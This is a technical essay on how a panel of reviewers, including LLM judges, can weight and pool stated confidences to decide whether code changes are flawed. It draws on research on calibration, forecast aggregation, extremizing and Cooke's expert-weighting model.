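Exaggerated confidence matters most near certainty. A vote at 99% weighs 4.60, more than eleven votes at 60% combined. If an overseer who states 99% is right only 80% of the time, that vote should weigh 1.39. A vote at 100% has infinite weight, so a single overseer who is certain and wrong would outvote any number of others. A panel that uses these weights needs to cap confidence, for instance at 95%, unless it has a record it can use to recalibrate the overseers' stated confidence.

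Correlated errors are harder to correct for. Kohli's nine LLM judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information, so multiplying nine likelihood ratios would count much of that information several times. Shapley and Grofman propose grouping voters whose errors are related into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then weighting each bloc as if it were one voter. If B and C are copies of the same model and always err together, they count as one vote at 60%. The odds of a flaw are then 9/1.5 = 6, which is a probability of 86%. But the method works well only if errors are nearly independent across blocs, and Kohli's judges shared many errors even when the judges came from different companies.

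### Confidence that already includes the base rate

So far, we have assumed that half of all changes are flawed. If only 10% are, the odds of a flaw are 1 to 9 before any overseer reports. The panel's conclusion should then depend on whether the overseers took this base rate into account.

If the overseers judged the code as though a flaw were as likely as not, their likelihood ratios are the same as before. The odds of a flaw are then 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, a probability of only 31%. Shapley and Grofman describe this as requiring a special majority for the less likely answer. In this example, "flawed" needs a lead of more than log 9 = 2.20 to win, but its lead is only log 4 = 1.39.

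Now suppose that each overseer's confidence already includes the base rate. A moved from odds of 1/9 to odds of 9, which takes a likelihood ratio of 81. B says "acceptable" at 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of a flaw, four times the base rate. B therefore moved from odds of 1/9 to odds of 2/3, a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of a flaw. The same is true of C. Together they give

1/9 × 81 × 6 × 6 = 324

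which is a probability of 99.7%. B and C voted "acceptable", yet their reports raise the probability of a flaw from A's 90%. This makes sense if B and C each found something suspicious in the code that A had not already counted, though not enough to make a flaw more likely than not.

When n overseers all include the base rate in their estimates, their joint odds are the product of their individual odds, divided by the prior odds raised to the power n−1. The division removes the extra copies of the base rate, so that it counts only once.

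The same division applies to anything else that all the overseers knew beforehand. Suppose 40% of changes as large as this one are flawed, and all three overseers knew it. B's and C's estimates of 40% then add nothing to that base rate. Only A learned something from the code, so the joint probability is A's 90%.

| Share of flawed changes | Whether the stated confidences include it | Probability of a flaw |
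|---|---|---|
| 50% | Makes no difference | 80% |
| 10% | No | 31% |
| 10% | Yes | 99.7% |
| 40%, for changes of this size | Yes | 90% |

The three votes are the same in every row. A panel therefore has to tell its overseers what base rate to assume. The panel could ask them to judge as though half of all similar changes were flawed, then apply the true share itself. But experienced reviewers may find it hard to set aside what they know about a codebase. If so, it is safer to tell everyone the base rate and divide it out afterwards.

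### Adding raw confidences

A simpler rule adds up the confidences on each side without taking logarithms. In the running example, this gives "acceptable", the opposite of the log-odds verdict. However, the rule counts a vote at 50% confidence half as much as one at 100%, even though a 50% vote contains no information.

On a panel of three, weighting votes by stated confidence nearly always gives the same result as a majority vote. If nobody states less than 50%, two votes add up to at least 1.0 and a lone dissenter can contribute at most 1.0. The dissenter can therefore tie, by stating 100% when the other two state 50%, but can never win. On larger panels, a confident minority can sometimes win. For example, two votes at 90% outweigh three at 55%, by 1.80 to 1.65.

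Some working systems also weight each judge by a fixed priority. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) describes a system that multiplies the confidences of three LLM judges by 6, 3 and 2 before adding them up. At 90% confidence, the first judge contributes 5.4. The other two can contribute at most 5.0 together, so the first judge's verdict stands even if both disagree with full confidence. The priorities matter more than the judges' confidences and need their own justification.

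### Following the most confident overseer

Another simple rule is to adopt the most confident overseer's verdict. With two overseers, this always gives the same result as log-odds weighting, but when there are more, the others' verdicts still have no effect, so A would prevail even against ten overseers at 60%.

Koriat tested the rule in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012) without letting participants talk to each other. In one experiment, 38 people decided which of two briefly shown displays contained an odd item, and Koriat then paired them for the analysis only. The better member of a pair was right 67.8% of the time on average. The more confident answer on each trial was right 69.9% of the time, and choosing it beat the better member in 18 of 19 pairs. When Koriat added a third person to each pair, the most confident answer was right 71.9% of the time.

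Koriat then asked participants which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes had the larger area, and included many pairs that most people get wrong.

| Whose answer counts | Pairs that most people judge correctly | Pairs that most people misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Better member | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| More confident member | 85.9% | 19.9% |

On the pairs that most people misjudge, following the less confident member worked best, giving the right answer 31.9% of the time. Similarly, if two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the one who wrongly says Sydney is likely to be more confident.

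### Kind and wicked cases

Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (2022), call a case "kind" when the available clues tend to point to the right answer and "wicked" when they tend to point to the wrong one. The researchers start from a model by Koriat, in which a person samples several clues, picks the answer that most of them favor, and is more confident the more the clues agree.

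Suppose a reviewer notices five independent clues in a code change. Each clue has a 70% chance of pointing to the right verdict in a kind case and a 30% chance in a wicked case.

| How the five clues divide | Reviewer is right, kind case | Reviewer is right, wicked case |
|---|---|---|
| Five to none (highest confidence) | 99% | 1% |
| Three to two (lowest confidence) | 70% | 30% |
| Average over all divisions | 84% | 16% |

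The reviewer's confidence depends only on how much the clues agree, so it is just as high in the wicked case as in the kind one. The misleading code changes in the previous section, with bugs that the project's tests miss, are wicked cases. Passing tests and tidy code are clues available to all reviewers, and the reviewer who notices the most of them will be the most confident that the change is acceptable.

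Litvinova and colleagues checked the model against two sets of medical readings. In one, 102 radiologists read mammograms twice, three to nine months apart, and changed their diagnosis in about one in five cases. In the other, 13 clinicians read 300 X-rays of the lower spine twice, three months apart, and changed their diagnosis in about one in eight. As the model predicts, the clinicians were most confident where their colleagues agreed with them, even though none of them knew the others' diagnoses. This was true whether or not the shared diagnosis was right.

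When a clinician's two readings of a case conflicted, choosing the more confident one was better than choosing at random. In kind cases, which most clinicians get right, it was also more accurate than the first reading. In wicked cases, which most get wrong, it should have been less accurate than the first reading but did about as well. This is somewhat reassuring, but all the mammograms that radiologists read twice came from women without cancer. In the wicked mammograms, most radiologists therefore saw cancer that wasn't there, so the results can't show what happens when most radiologists confidently miss a tumor.

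Following the most confident overseer can thus improve accuracy overall while reducing it on the cases that matter most. In Koriat's experiment, the rule was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the better member on the kind pairs and 6.7 points less accurate on the wicked ones. At those rates, it would raise overall accuracy as long as fewer than a third of cases were wicked. But if a panel exists to catch subtle bugs, and those bugs make up most of the wicked cases, the rule may do more harm than the overall accuracy suggests.

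A panel can't avoid this by using the rule only in kind cases, because nobody knows in advance which cases are kind. Litvinova, Herzog and Hertwig (2016), who studied how to combine one person's repeated judgments, concluded that when in doubt, averaging confidence is safer than following the most confident judgment. Discussion may not help either. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015), Koriat had real pairs discuss such questions, and they became more accurate on kind items but less accurate, and more confident, on wicked ones.

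### Students guessing coins and doctors diagnosing patients

*Group Decisions Based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2020) tested the log-odds weights under conditions that suit them. Each of 21 students, in seven groups of three, watched a rapid sequence of 11 to 13 red and blue disks and judged whether it came from a fair coin or from one that produced 60% red. The students knew that both coins were equally likely and stated their confidence as a probability from 50% to 100%. Each member of a group saw a different sequence from the same coin, so their evidence was independent. Earlier research had also shown that people are well calibrated on this task.

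The researchers counted a decision as correct if it matched the coin that the group's disks favored when combined. Majority voting was correct in 66.7% of trials, and voting with log-odds weights was correct in 76.2%. The real groups, who discussed their evidence before deciding, were also correct in 76.2%.

That is a gain of 9.5 percentage points, but it amounts to only eight of 84 group decisions. The mix of scenarios also deliberately favored confidence weighting, since in two of the four a confident individual should overrule an unsure majority. In one of these, the evidence justified 76% confidence for one student and 51% for each of the other two. Such splits could be much rarer in ordinary cases, which would make the gain smaller.

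The real groups weighted their members more equally than the formula does and were less confident in the result. With the average adjustments that Meyen and colleagues estimated, such a group would still call the code change in the running example flawed, but with about 58% confidence instead of 80%.

The results in medicine were different. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed two experiments with British general practitioners. In the first, 260 doctors diagnosed nine written cases, and in the second, 30 doctors diagnosed 12 patients played by actors. A computer suggested possible diagnoses to some of the doctors in the first experiment, and to all of the doctors in the second for half their patients.

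Blanchard and colleagues formed virtual groups of three to nine doctors and compared several rules for choosing a group's diagnosis. These included taking the most common diagnosis (plurality), the most confident doctor's diagnosis, and the most common diagnosis among the three most confident doctors. Neither rule based on confidence beat plurality in any of the five experimental conditions. With the actors, the confidence rules were no better than a single doctor. Following the most experienced doctor generally made things worse.

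Much of the difference lies in what the confidence ratings meant. The doctors rated their confidence from 1 to 8 or from 1 to 10, not as a probability. One doctor's 5 may mean the same as another's 8, so following the highest rating can mean following whoever habitually uses high numbers. Koriat removed these differences by rescaling everyone's ratings to the same average and spread, though in the first experiment the unscaled ratings gave a similar result. Koriat notes that habitual confidence is only weakly related to knowledge, which makes it a poor guide to skill.

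The doctors' confidence was also a poor predictor of whether their diagnoses were right. For the written cases, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by only about 1.2, and for the actors there was no relationship. The students, by contrast, could judge fairly well how lopsided their sequence of disks had been.

Blanchard and colleagues did not test the log-odds weights either. Their confidence rules discard most of a group's votes, which loses useful evidence even when confidence is informative, and loses more in a large group. Plurality also has an advantage when doctors can name any disease, because wrong answers tend to scatter over many diagnoses, whereas in a yes-or-no judgment all the wrong votes go to the same answer. The doctors' results are therefore strong evidence against following the most confident person when confidence is stated on an unchecked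 scale, but weaker evidence against weighting votes by calibrated probabilities.

### Overconfident LLM judges

LLM judges readily give a probability when asked, but it may not be reliable enough to use as a weight. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Tian, Han and colleagues had 14 models choose the better of two answers and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The models were tested on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs in which one answer is right and the other subtly wrong. For each model, the researchers sorted verdicts into bands of similar confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, a measure known as expected calibration error.

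| Judge | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 points |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 points |

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better calibrated. Among these models, the least accurate judges were the most overconfident, which is especially harmful in a weighted vote. Mistral Nemo was wrong so often that the optimal weight for its votes would be −1.37, but its stated confidence, taken at face value, would give it one of the heaviest votes on the panel.

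Adding up raw confidences was right 80.00% of the time, the same as a plain majority vote. The best simple weighting scheme divided each confidence by its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and falls to zero at certainty. Like the log-odds weights, this strongly favors judgments made with near certainty. It was right 81.71% of the time, only six more pairs out of 350 than the majority vote.

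Letting a model read the judges' explanations helped more. When Qwen3 received every judge's verdict, confidence and reasons and then made its own choice, it was right 86.29% of the time. It overruled the majority correctly on 34 pairs and wrongly on 12. But GPT-4o in the same role was right only 49.71% of the time, much less often than a simple vote. DeepSeek-R1, asked the original question ten times with some randomness, reached 85.43% by a majority vote among its own answers, which was better than the panel of 14 judges did with any of the simple voting rules.

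Other audits suggest the problem is widespread among smaller and older models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that the models it covers stated an average confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Under some wordings of the question, many replies contained no readable confidence. A panel then has to decide how to weight these votes, and dropping them silently could bias the result.

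*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence that 30 open models stated with the probability that each model internally assigned to its answer. Across individual questions, the two had an average correlation of only 0.135. The internal probabilities can be wrong too, so the low correlation doesn't prove that stated confidence is useless. But stated confidence had a calibration error of 29 points in models with instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and 19 points in models without it.

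Stated confidences also cluster around a few values. Zhang and colleagues found that some models report a confidence of 8 or 10 out of 10 on almost everything, and if every judge reports 8, a weighted vote is just a majority vote. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes the same problem in training, where weights based on stated confidence took only a few distinct values and barely changed what the model learned.

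When overseers state their confidence in words, such as "I am fairly sure", someone must also decide what probability the words stand for before weighting the vote. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three ways to do this: people can assign a number to each phrase, a program can learn the numbers from a small set of cases with known answers, or another LLM can interpret the phrase in context. According to the same paper, a model's stated confidence, whether in words or numbers, may reflect a learned style of communication rather than how certain the model is.

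### Weighting repeated answers and training for it

Most experiments with confidence-weighted voting among LLMs use repeated answers from one model to the same question, not a panel of different judges. This avoids one of the doctors' problems, because the same model presumably uses the confidence scale in much the same way each time. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives a hypothetical case in which right answers have twice the weight of wrong ones, and the vote needs only a quarter as many answers as an unweighted vote to be right 90% of the time. The paper's experiments asked for confidence in a separate step after the model had answered, so that the request could not influence the answer.

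Real confidences separate right from wrong answers less neatly, but training can improve them. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in several ways. The usual method, GRPO, rewards only right final answers. RLCR also rewards the model for stating a confidence that matches whether it was right. Their own method, RLCM, rewards the model for being more confident at points in its reasoning from which it usually reaches the right answer than at points from which it usually fails.

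Each model then answered problems several times, and each answer's score was the sum of the raw confidences behind it. Because these problems have many possible wrong answers, weighting votes this way can change the outcome more easily than in a yes-or-no vote.

| Training method | Single answer | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCM | 62.7% | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| GRPO | 62.9% | 71.9% | 72.3% |
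| RLCR | 58.9% | 68.3% | 67.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from voting itself rather than from weighting the votes by confidence. For RLCM, a plain majority vote adds 10.6 percentage points to the accuracy of a single answer, and weighting by confidence adds another 1.5. For GRPO, weighting adds 0.4 points, and for RLCR it makes the vote slightly less accurate.

RLCR is also the only one of the three that weighted votes by the confidence the model stated in words or numbers. For the other two, Wang and colleagues used a probe, a small network that estimates from the model's internal state how likely the answer is to be right. A developer can attach a probe to its own model, but a panel that reaches its judges only through other companies' services usually has to rely on the confidence the judges state.

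## Averaging probabilities or adding up evidence

If overseers report the probability of a flaw instead of a vote, a panel can combine the numbers directly. The simplest method is the linear pool, which is an average of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights add up to 1, and each of the n overseers gets a weight of 1/n unless their records justify a different one. In the running example, this method gives the 57% from the first section.

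The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. A's log-odds are 2.20 and B's and C's are −0.41 each, so the average is 0.46, which is a probability of 61%. Adding the log-odds gave 80% in the previous section.

All three results put the probability of a flaw above 50%, but only the 80% result would justify a report under the first section's stricter 75% threshold.

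The linear and logarithmic pools differ most when an expert is nearly certain. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) describes a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing and gives it a probability of 0.04%, splitting the rest evenly between the other two. A second expert does the same with the second bed. The monster is almost surely under the third bed, but the linear pool gives that bed only 49.98%, because both experts gave it that probability. The logarithmic pool gives it about 95%. But the logarithmic pool, like the log-odds weights, needs a cap on extreme probabilities.

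The linear pool's result also depends on whether the panel averages before or after taking new evidence into account. Suppose only A and B are on the panel, with 90% and 40% probabilities that the code is flawed, and the code then fails a test that flawed code is three times as likely to fail as sound code. If the panel averages first, the linear pool goes from 65% to 85%. If A and B each take the test into account first, the linear pool gives 82%. The logarithmic pool gives 88% in either order.

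Neyman notes that the linear pool often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit past data. But the logarithmic pool has typically done better than the linear pool on real forecasts.

### Shared and separate evidence

Neither pool can produce a probability above the highest one any overseer reported. Whether the combined probability should be higher than that depends on how much evidence the overseers share.

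*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Somebody draws one at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is two-headed. Each sees one toss come up heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1 and each forecaster says 2/3.

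If both saw the same toss, the joint answer is also 2/3, because the second report adds nothing to the first. If they saw different tosses, each toss doubles the odds, raising them from 1 to 4, and the joint answer is 4/5. The reports are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can be right in both. Similarly, if two overseers each put the probability of a flaw at 2/3, the panel needs to know whether they saw the same failing test or two different ones.

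Overseers who look at different things don't necessarily have independent evidence either. In an example of Neyman's, a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely, and two experts predict tomorrow's toss. Each has seen a different toss come up heads and says 2/3. Combining what they saw gives 3/4, not the 4/5 that independent evidence would give. Even if we knew tomorrow's result, we would still be unsure how biased the coin is, so one head would still make another more likely. In code review, two separate warning signs might both appear because the author was in a hurry, in which case they would count for less than two independent signs.

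Two pieces of evidence can also be more informative together than separately. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) describe two experts who each see one random bit and are asked whether the two bits differ. Each expert can only say 50%, but the two bits together determine the answer. This could happen if B reads a function that returns meters while C reads the code that calls it and expects feet. No method of pooling two reports of 50% will find the bug, so B and C would have to tell each other what they saw.

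### Extremizing

Most panels fall somewhere between fully shared and fully separate evidence. Extremizing means pooling the probabilities and then pushing the result away from the prior, the probability before anyone looked at the case. For the logarithmic pool, the formula is

pooled odds = prior odds × (g / prior odds)^d

where g is the geometric mean of the overseers' odds, the nth root of their product. An exponent d of 1 gives the ordinary logarithmic pool. If d equals the number of overseers, the formula adds up all their evidence and counts the prior once. In the running example, with an even prior, d = 1 gives 61%, d = 2 gives 72% and d = 3 gives 80%.

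The push has to start from the prior, not from 50%. Suppose 10% of changes are flawed and three overseers, who all know this, each report 30%. They have all found something suspicious, so the pooled probability should rise above 30%, and with d = 2 it rises to 62%. Starting from 50% would instead lower it to 16%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averaged probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. One reason is that probabilities stop at 0 and 1. A forecaster who ought to say 98% can err upwards by at most two points but downwards by far more, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Averaging log-odds arguably avoids this problem. The second reason applies whether one averages probabilities or log-odds. Forecasters stay closer to 50% because they know they are missing information, but the group as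 a whole is missing less of it than any one member.

How far to push depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar model all the relevant information as a large pool of tiny pieces for and against an event. Each forecaster sees the total of some of the pieces and reports a calibrated probability. If all forecasters see equal amounts and any two share the same proportion of what they see, the right amount of extremizing depends on the effective number of votes, calculated with that proportion in place of the error correlation. When each forecaster sees only a small part of the pool, d is approximately equal to this number. If any two of the three overseers share 39% of their information, d is about 1.7, and the probability of a flaw in the running example is about 69%. The model also implies that a small push towards the nearer extreme is more likely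 to help than to hurt, unless everybody has the same information.

Satopää and colleagues tested the model on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. They used probability estimates for 123 world events from 44 "super-forecasters", chosen from the top 1% of the previous year. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better.

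| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always forecasting the base rate | 0.152 |
| Linear pool | 0.132 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.128 |
| Pool extremized by the overlap model | 0.123 |

The last step gains only 0.005 per event on average, or about 0.6 in total over 123 events, which is less than the penalty for a single confidently wrong forecast.

Extremizing generally improved the project's average forecasts, but the average of a team of super-forecasters often needed very little or none. The researchers explain that the team members were well informed and worked together, so each member's forecast already included most of what the team knew. Forecasters who rated their own expertise higher also seemed to need less extremizing. A panel of overseers who have discussed a case at length should therefore extremize less than a panel whose members worked separately.

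In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) developed a rule with one adjustable parameter and drew on data from over 1,300 experts. According to Neyman, they found that weights adding up to 2, equivalent to d = 2, worked well, which provides a rough default.

The linear pool can be extremized too. Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue that a weighted average fails to collect the forecasters' information and propose moving it away from the prior by a constant factor. Neyman and Roughgarden worked out what this guarantees in the worst case if each additional expert's information is, roughly, worth less than the last one's. They score a rule 0 if it does no better than the prior and 1 if it does as well as someone who knows everything the experts know. With three experts, trusting one at random guarantees 0.333, averaging guarantees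 0.520 and extremizing the average guarantees 0.596. No rule that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 0.556, so a panel that wants to extremize would benefit from finding out the base rate.

These arguments depend on forecasters being calibrated. The LLM judges that Tian and colleagues tested were badly overconfident, so extremizing their average would make it even more overconfident. A panel should recalibrate such judges first.

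### Pooling forecasts by AI models

Recent work on AI forecasters mostly supports averaging, and learned weights when there is enough data to fit them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an LLM forecasting system, finds that averaging several independent forecasts of the same question is far better than using one. Additional forecasts help less after the first handful, and the system uses ten. Taking the median, or dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging, works about as well. Ten runs of one system probably rely on much the same knowledge, so averaging suits them better than multiplying their odds.

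In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models from several companies about questions on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. He compared simple pools with two rules trained on 160 older questions: a small neural network and a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each model. He tested them on 94 questions that were settled after every model's training data ended. Both learned rules had better Brier scores than every single model and every simple pool. The logistic regression did about as well as the neural network, which suggests the gain came from weighting the models rather than from anything more complicated.

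Douven also found that old questions can be misleading. The leading models appeared to be 35.8% better than small, locally run models on the full set, but 8.9% better on questions whose answers no model could have seen in training. A panel that sets weights from old cases may therefore reward models for remembering the answers. The prediction market was still much more accurate than the models.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, asked whether two weaker models can replace a stronger one. They used 70 forecasters, each a model with a particular prompt and access to information, and sorted them into 16 groups whose members had answered the same questions. When combined by a linear pool with learned weights, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the group's strongest member in 11 groups, and at least one came within 5% of its Brier score in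 all 16. But each group had about 70 pairs, so the best pair would look good partly by luck. Adding more models to a pair didn't consistently help.

The learned weights in this experiment did not have to add up to 1, so fitting them to the data determined both whom to trust and how far to push the result. A panel with a few hundred settled cases can fit its weights the same way instead of guessing d. With only a dozen cases, it would probably do better with a simple average.

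### When peers disagree

Philosophers have debated a two-person version of this problem. Epistemic peers are people who are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. In 2007, Adam Elga and David Christensen defended the equal-weight view, that peers who discover they disagree should give each other's opinion as much weight as their own. A common reading is that they should split the difference, so that 90% and 40% become 65%. Elga's version is about which peer is more likely to be right and doesn't require averaging.

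In Christensen's well-known example, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They looked at the same bill and are equally good at arithmetic. Neither has grounds to assume that the other made the mistake, so each should become much less confident in their own answer.

*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) proposes multiplying the peers' odds instead of averaging their probabilities. The two rules give the same result when peers are equally confident in opposite answers, but different results in other cases.

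| Probabilities the peers report | Splitting the difference | Multiplying the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% and 40% | 65% | 86% |
| 80% and 80% | 80% | 94% |

In the last row, agreement makes both peers more confident than either was alone. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy and argue that a rule that never allows it is defective. Their rule follows from Bayes' theorem if each peer starts from an even prior and treats the other's probability as new, independent evidence.

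Multiplying odds relies heavily on the assumption that each peer has separate evidence. If twenty peers each report 55%, multiplying their odds gives 98%. This is reasonable if each of them found a separate weak clue, but absurd if they all read the same newspaper article. Splitting the difference assumes roughly the opposite, that a peer's report contains no new evidence and only shows how the peer interpreted evidence both people already had.

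However, even peers with identical evidence can reasonably become more confident when they agree. If both friends get $43, each should be surer of the sum than before, although they looked at the same bill, because they did the arithmetic separately and were unlikely to make the same slip. Agreement is therefore informative when peers are unlikely to make the same mistakes, and having the same evidence is only one reason they might. When LLM judges read the same code and share many of their errors, but not all, multiplying their odds makes the combined judgment too confident, and averaging may not make it confident enough. Extremizing with a d between 1 and the number of judges is a reasonable compromise between the two philosophical positions.

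### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Averaging also has a problem when overseers agree on a conclusion but disagree about the judgments behind it. *Confidence, aggregation and decision* (Hill, 2026) describes a central bank committee that wants to raise interest rates only if the effect on both the labor market and real estate would be limited. Laura, a labor market specialist, thinks a limited effect is 90% likely in the labor market but only 10% likely in real estate. Ray, a real estate specialist, assigns the reverse probabilities. Both conclude that there is a 9% chance of a limited effect on both.

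Laura and Ray both gave 9%, so the linear pool is also 9%, whatever their weights. But each reached that number by being pessimistic about the other's field. If the committee trusted Laura on labor and Ray on real estate, and treated the two effects as independent, it would get 81%. Hill follows earlier writers in calling this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. It could easily happen in code review if a security specialist and a performance specialist both rejected a change, each because of the part they understood less well.

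Giving Laura more weight overall can't solve the problem, because she would then have more say about real estate too. In Hill's proposal, an expert's say varies with how much confidence their judgment deserves on each issue. Each expert's probabilities are a best guess surrounded by alternatives, and moving away from the guess is harder on issues where the expert is more confident. The experts compromise by setting aside the beliefs they hold with less confidence until the remaining ones are consistent. In the version for probabilities, the result is the set of probabilities that minimizes

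the sum, over all experts i and issues j, of wᵢⱼ × distance(pⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is expert i's view on issue j, pⱼ is the pooled view, and wᵢⱼ is the expert's weight on that issue. Hill shows that the familiar pools are special cases in which each expert's confidence is the same on every issue. Measuring distance by squared differences then gives the linear pool, and measuring it by relative entropy gives the logarithmic pool.

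Suppose each specialist gets three times the other's weight in their own field, and neither has much confidence in the joint estimate.

| Method | Limited effect on labor | Limited effect on real estate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laura | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ray | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| Logarithmic pool of all four combinations, equal weights | 50% | 50% | 25% |
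| Hill's rule | 70% | 70% | 40% |

The logarithmic pool also gives a result other than the 9% if the committee applies it to all four combinations of outcomes, but it still doesn't account for which member specializes in which field. Hill's rule does, by moving the probability for each field towards the specialist's estimate.

The 40% is somewhat doubtful, however. If each effect has a 70% chance of being limited, the chance that both are limited can be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Hill's rule gives 40% because that is the value closest to the 9% that Laura and Ray agreed on. But they both got 9% by treating the two effects as independent, and independence would now give 49%. Hill notes that the method can also use the experts' opinions about how the issues are related, which seems better here.

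The proposal is theoretical, and someone still has to supply the weights, based on either the experts' own confidence or an outside assessment of their expertise. Even without using the proposal, a panel can take the most useful step, which is to ask overseers for separate probabilities that the code is secure and that it is fast enough. The panel can then see whether the overseers agree about what is wrong with the code or only that it should be rejected.

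## Weighting overseers by their track record

A panel can find out how much to trust its overseers by testing them on cases with known answers, such as old code changes whose bugs are now known. It can then use the results to recalibrate the confidence that overseers state and to give the better overseers more weight.

In a vote with log-odds weights, each overseer's weight already comes from their confidence, recalibrated using their track record, so raising that weight for a good overall record would count the record twice. A panel needs separate weights if its overseers give only verdicts or if it averages their probabilities.

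### Recalibrating stated confidence

Recalibration takes four steps:

1. Collect past cases with known answers, along with the verdict and confidence that each overseer gave before learning the answer.
2. For each overseer, sort the verdicts into bands of similar confidence and calculate how often the verdicts in each band were right, or fit a curve through all of them.
3. In a new case, replace the overseer's stated confidence with the success rate from the band or curve.
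4. Combine the new numbers with the panel's usual rule.

In the running example, suppose A was right in 65% of the many past cases where A stated 90% confidence. A's vote now multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.65/0.35 = 1.86 instead of 9. B's and C's votes together still divide the odds by 2.25, so the odds are 0.83 and the probability of a flaw falls from 80% to 45%. A's 65% is just short of the 69% needed to outweigh the other two.

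The panel should treat B and C the same way. If they were right in only 55% of the cases where they said 60%, the probability of a flaw goes back up to 55%. Correcting only the overseer who sounds most confident would bias the panel against that overseer.

Bands work badly when an overseer has few past cases at a given confidence. A curve uses the whole record at once. The simplest kind, temperature scaling, multiplies all of an overseer's log-odds by the same number. For A this number would be about 0.28, which turns 90% into 65%, 99% into 78% and 60% into 53%. Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers:

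corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

For the probability of a flaw, *a* corrects exaggeration and *b* corrects a general lean towards "flawed" or "acceptable". More flexible curves can fit more unusual habits but need more data.

Each overseer needs their own calibration curve, since some overstate their confidence more than others. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which tests panels of language models on accounting rules, cites a 2024 finding by Liu and colleagues that scaling each model separately before combining them reduced calibration error by 46%.

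Even calibrated overseers can form an overconfident panel if they share errors. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), an ensemble of language models had an average confidence of 99.1% in its combined answers but was right only 76.9% of the time. The remedy is to fit another calibration curve to the panel's combined output, preferably on cases not used to fit the individual overseers' curves.

### Cooke's classical model

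The best-known system for weighting experts by their record is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues developed in the late 1980s. Organizations have used it to assess volcanic hazards, nuclear safety and food-borne disease, where experts must estimate quantities that nobody can measure in time.

The experts first answer seed questions from their own field, whose answers the organizers know but the experts do not. For each question, an expert usually gives three values that the expert thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. For example, an engineer might say 10, 40 and 90 for the number of bugs that users reported in last year's release. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, if an expert is calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the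 highest.

The calibration score measures how well the actual shares fit this pattern. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. If N is the number of seed questions, sₖ the share of true answers in bin k and pₖ the expected share, the first step is to calculate

T = 2N × the sum of sₖ × log(sₖ/pₖ) over the four bins

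The score is the chance that a calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, according to a standard approximation (the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). Here is what it gives for ten seed questions:

| True answers in each bin, lowest to highest | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 |
| 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.014 |

The last expert was surprised by five of the ten answers but should have been surprised by only one. This expert's score is about one-sixtieth of the first expert's.

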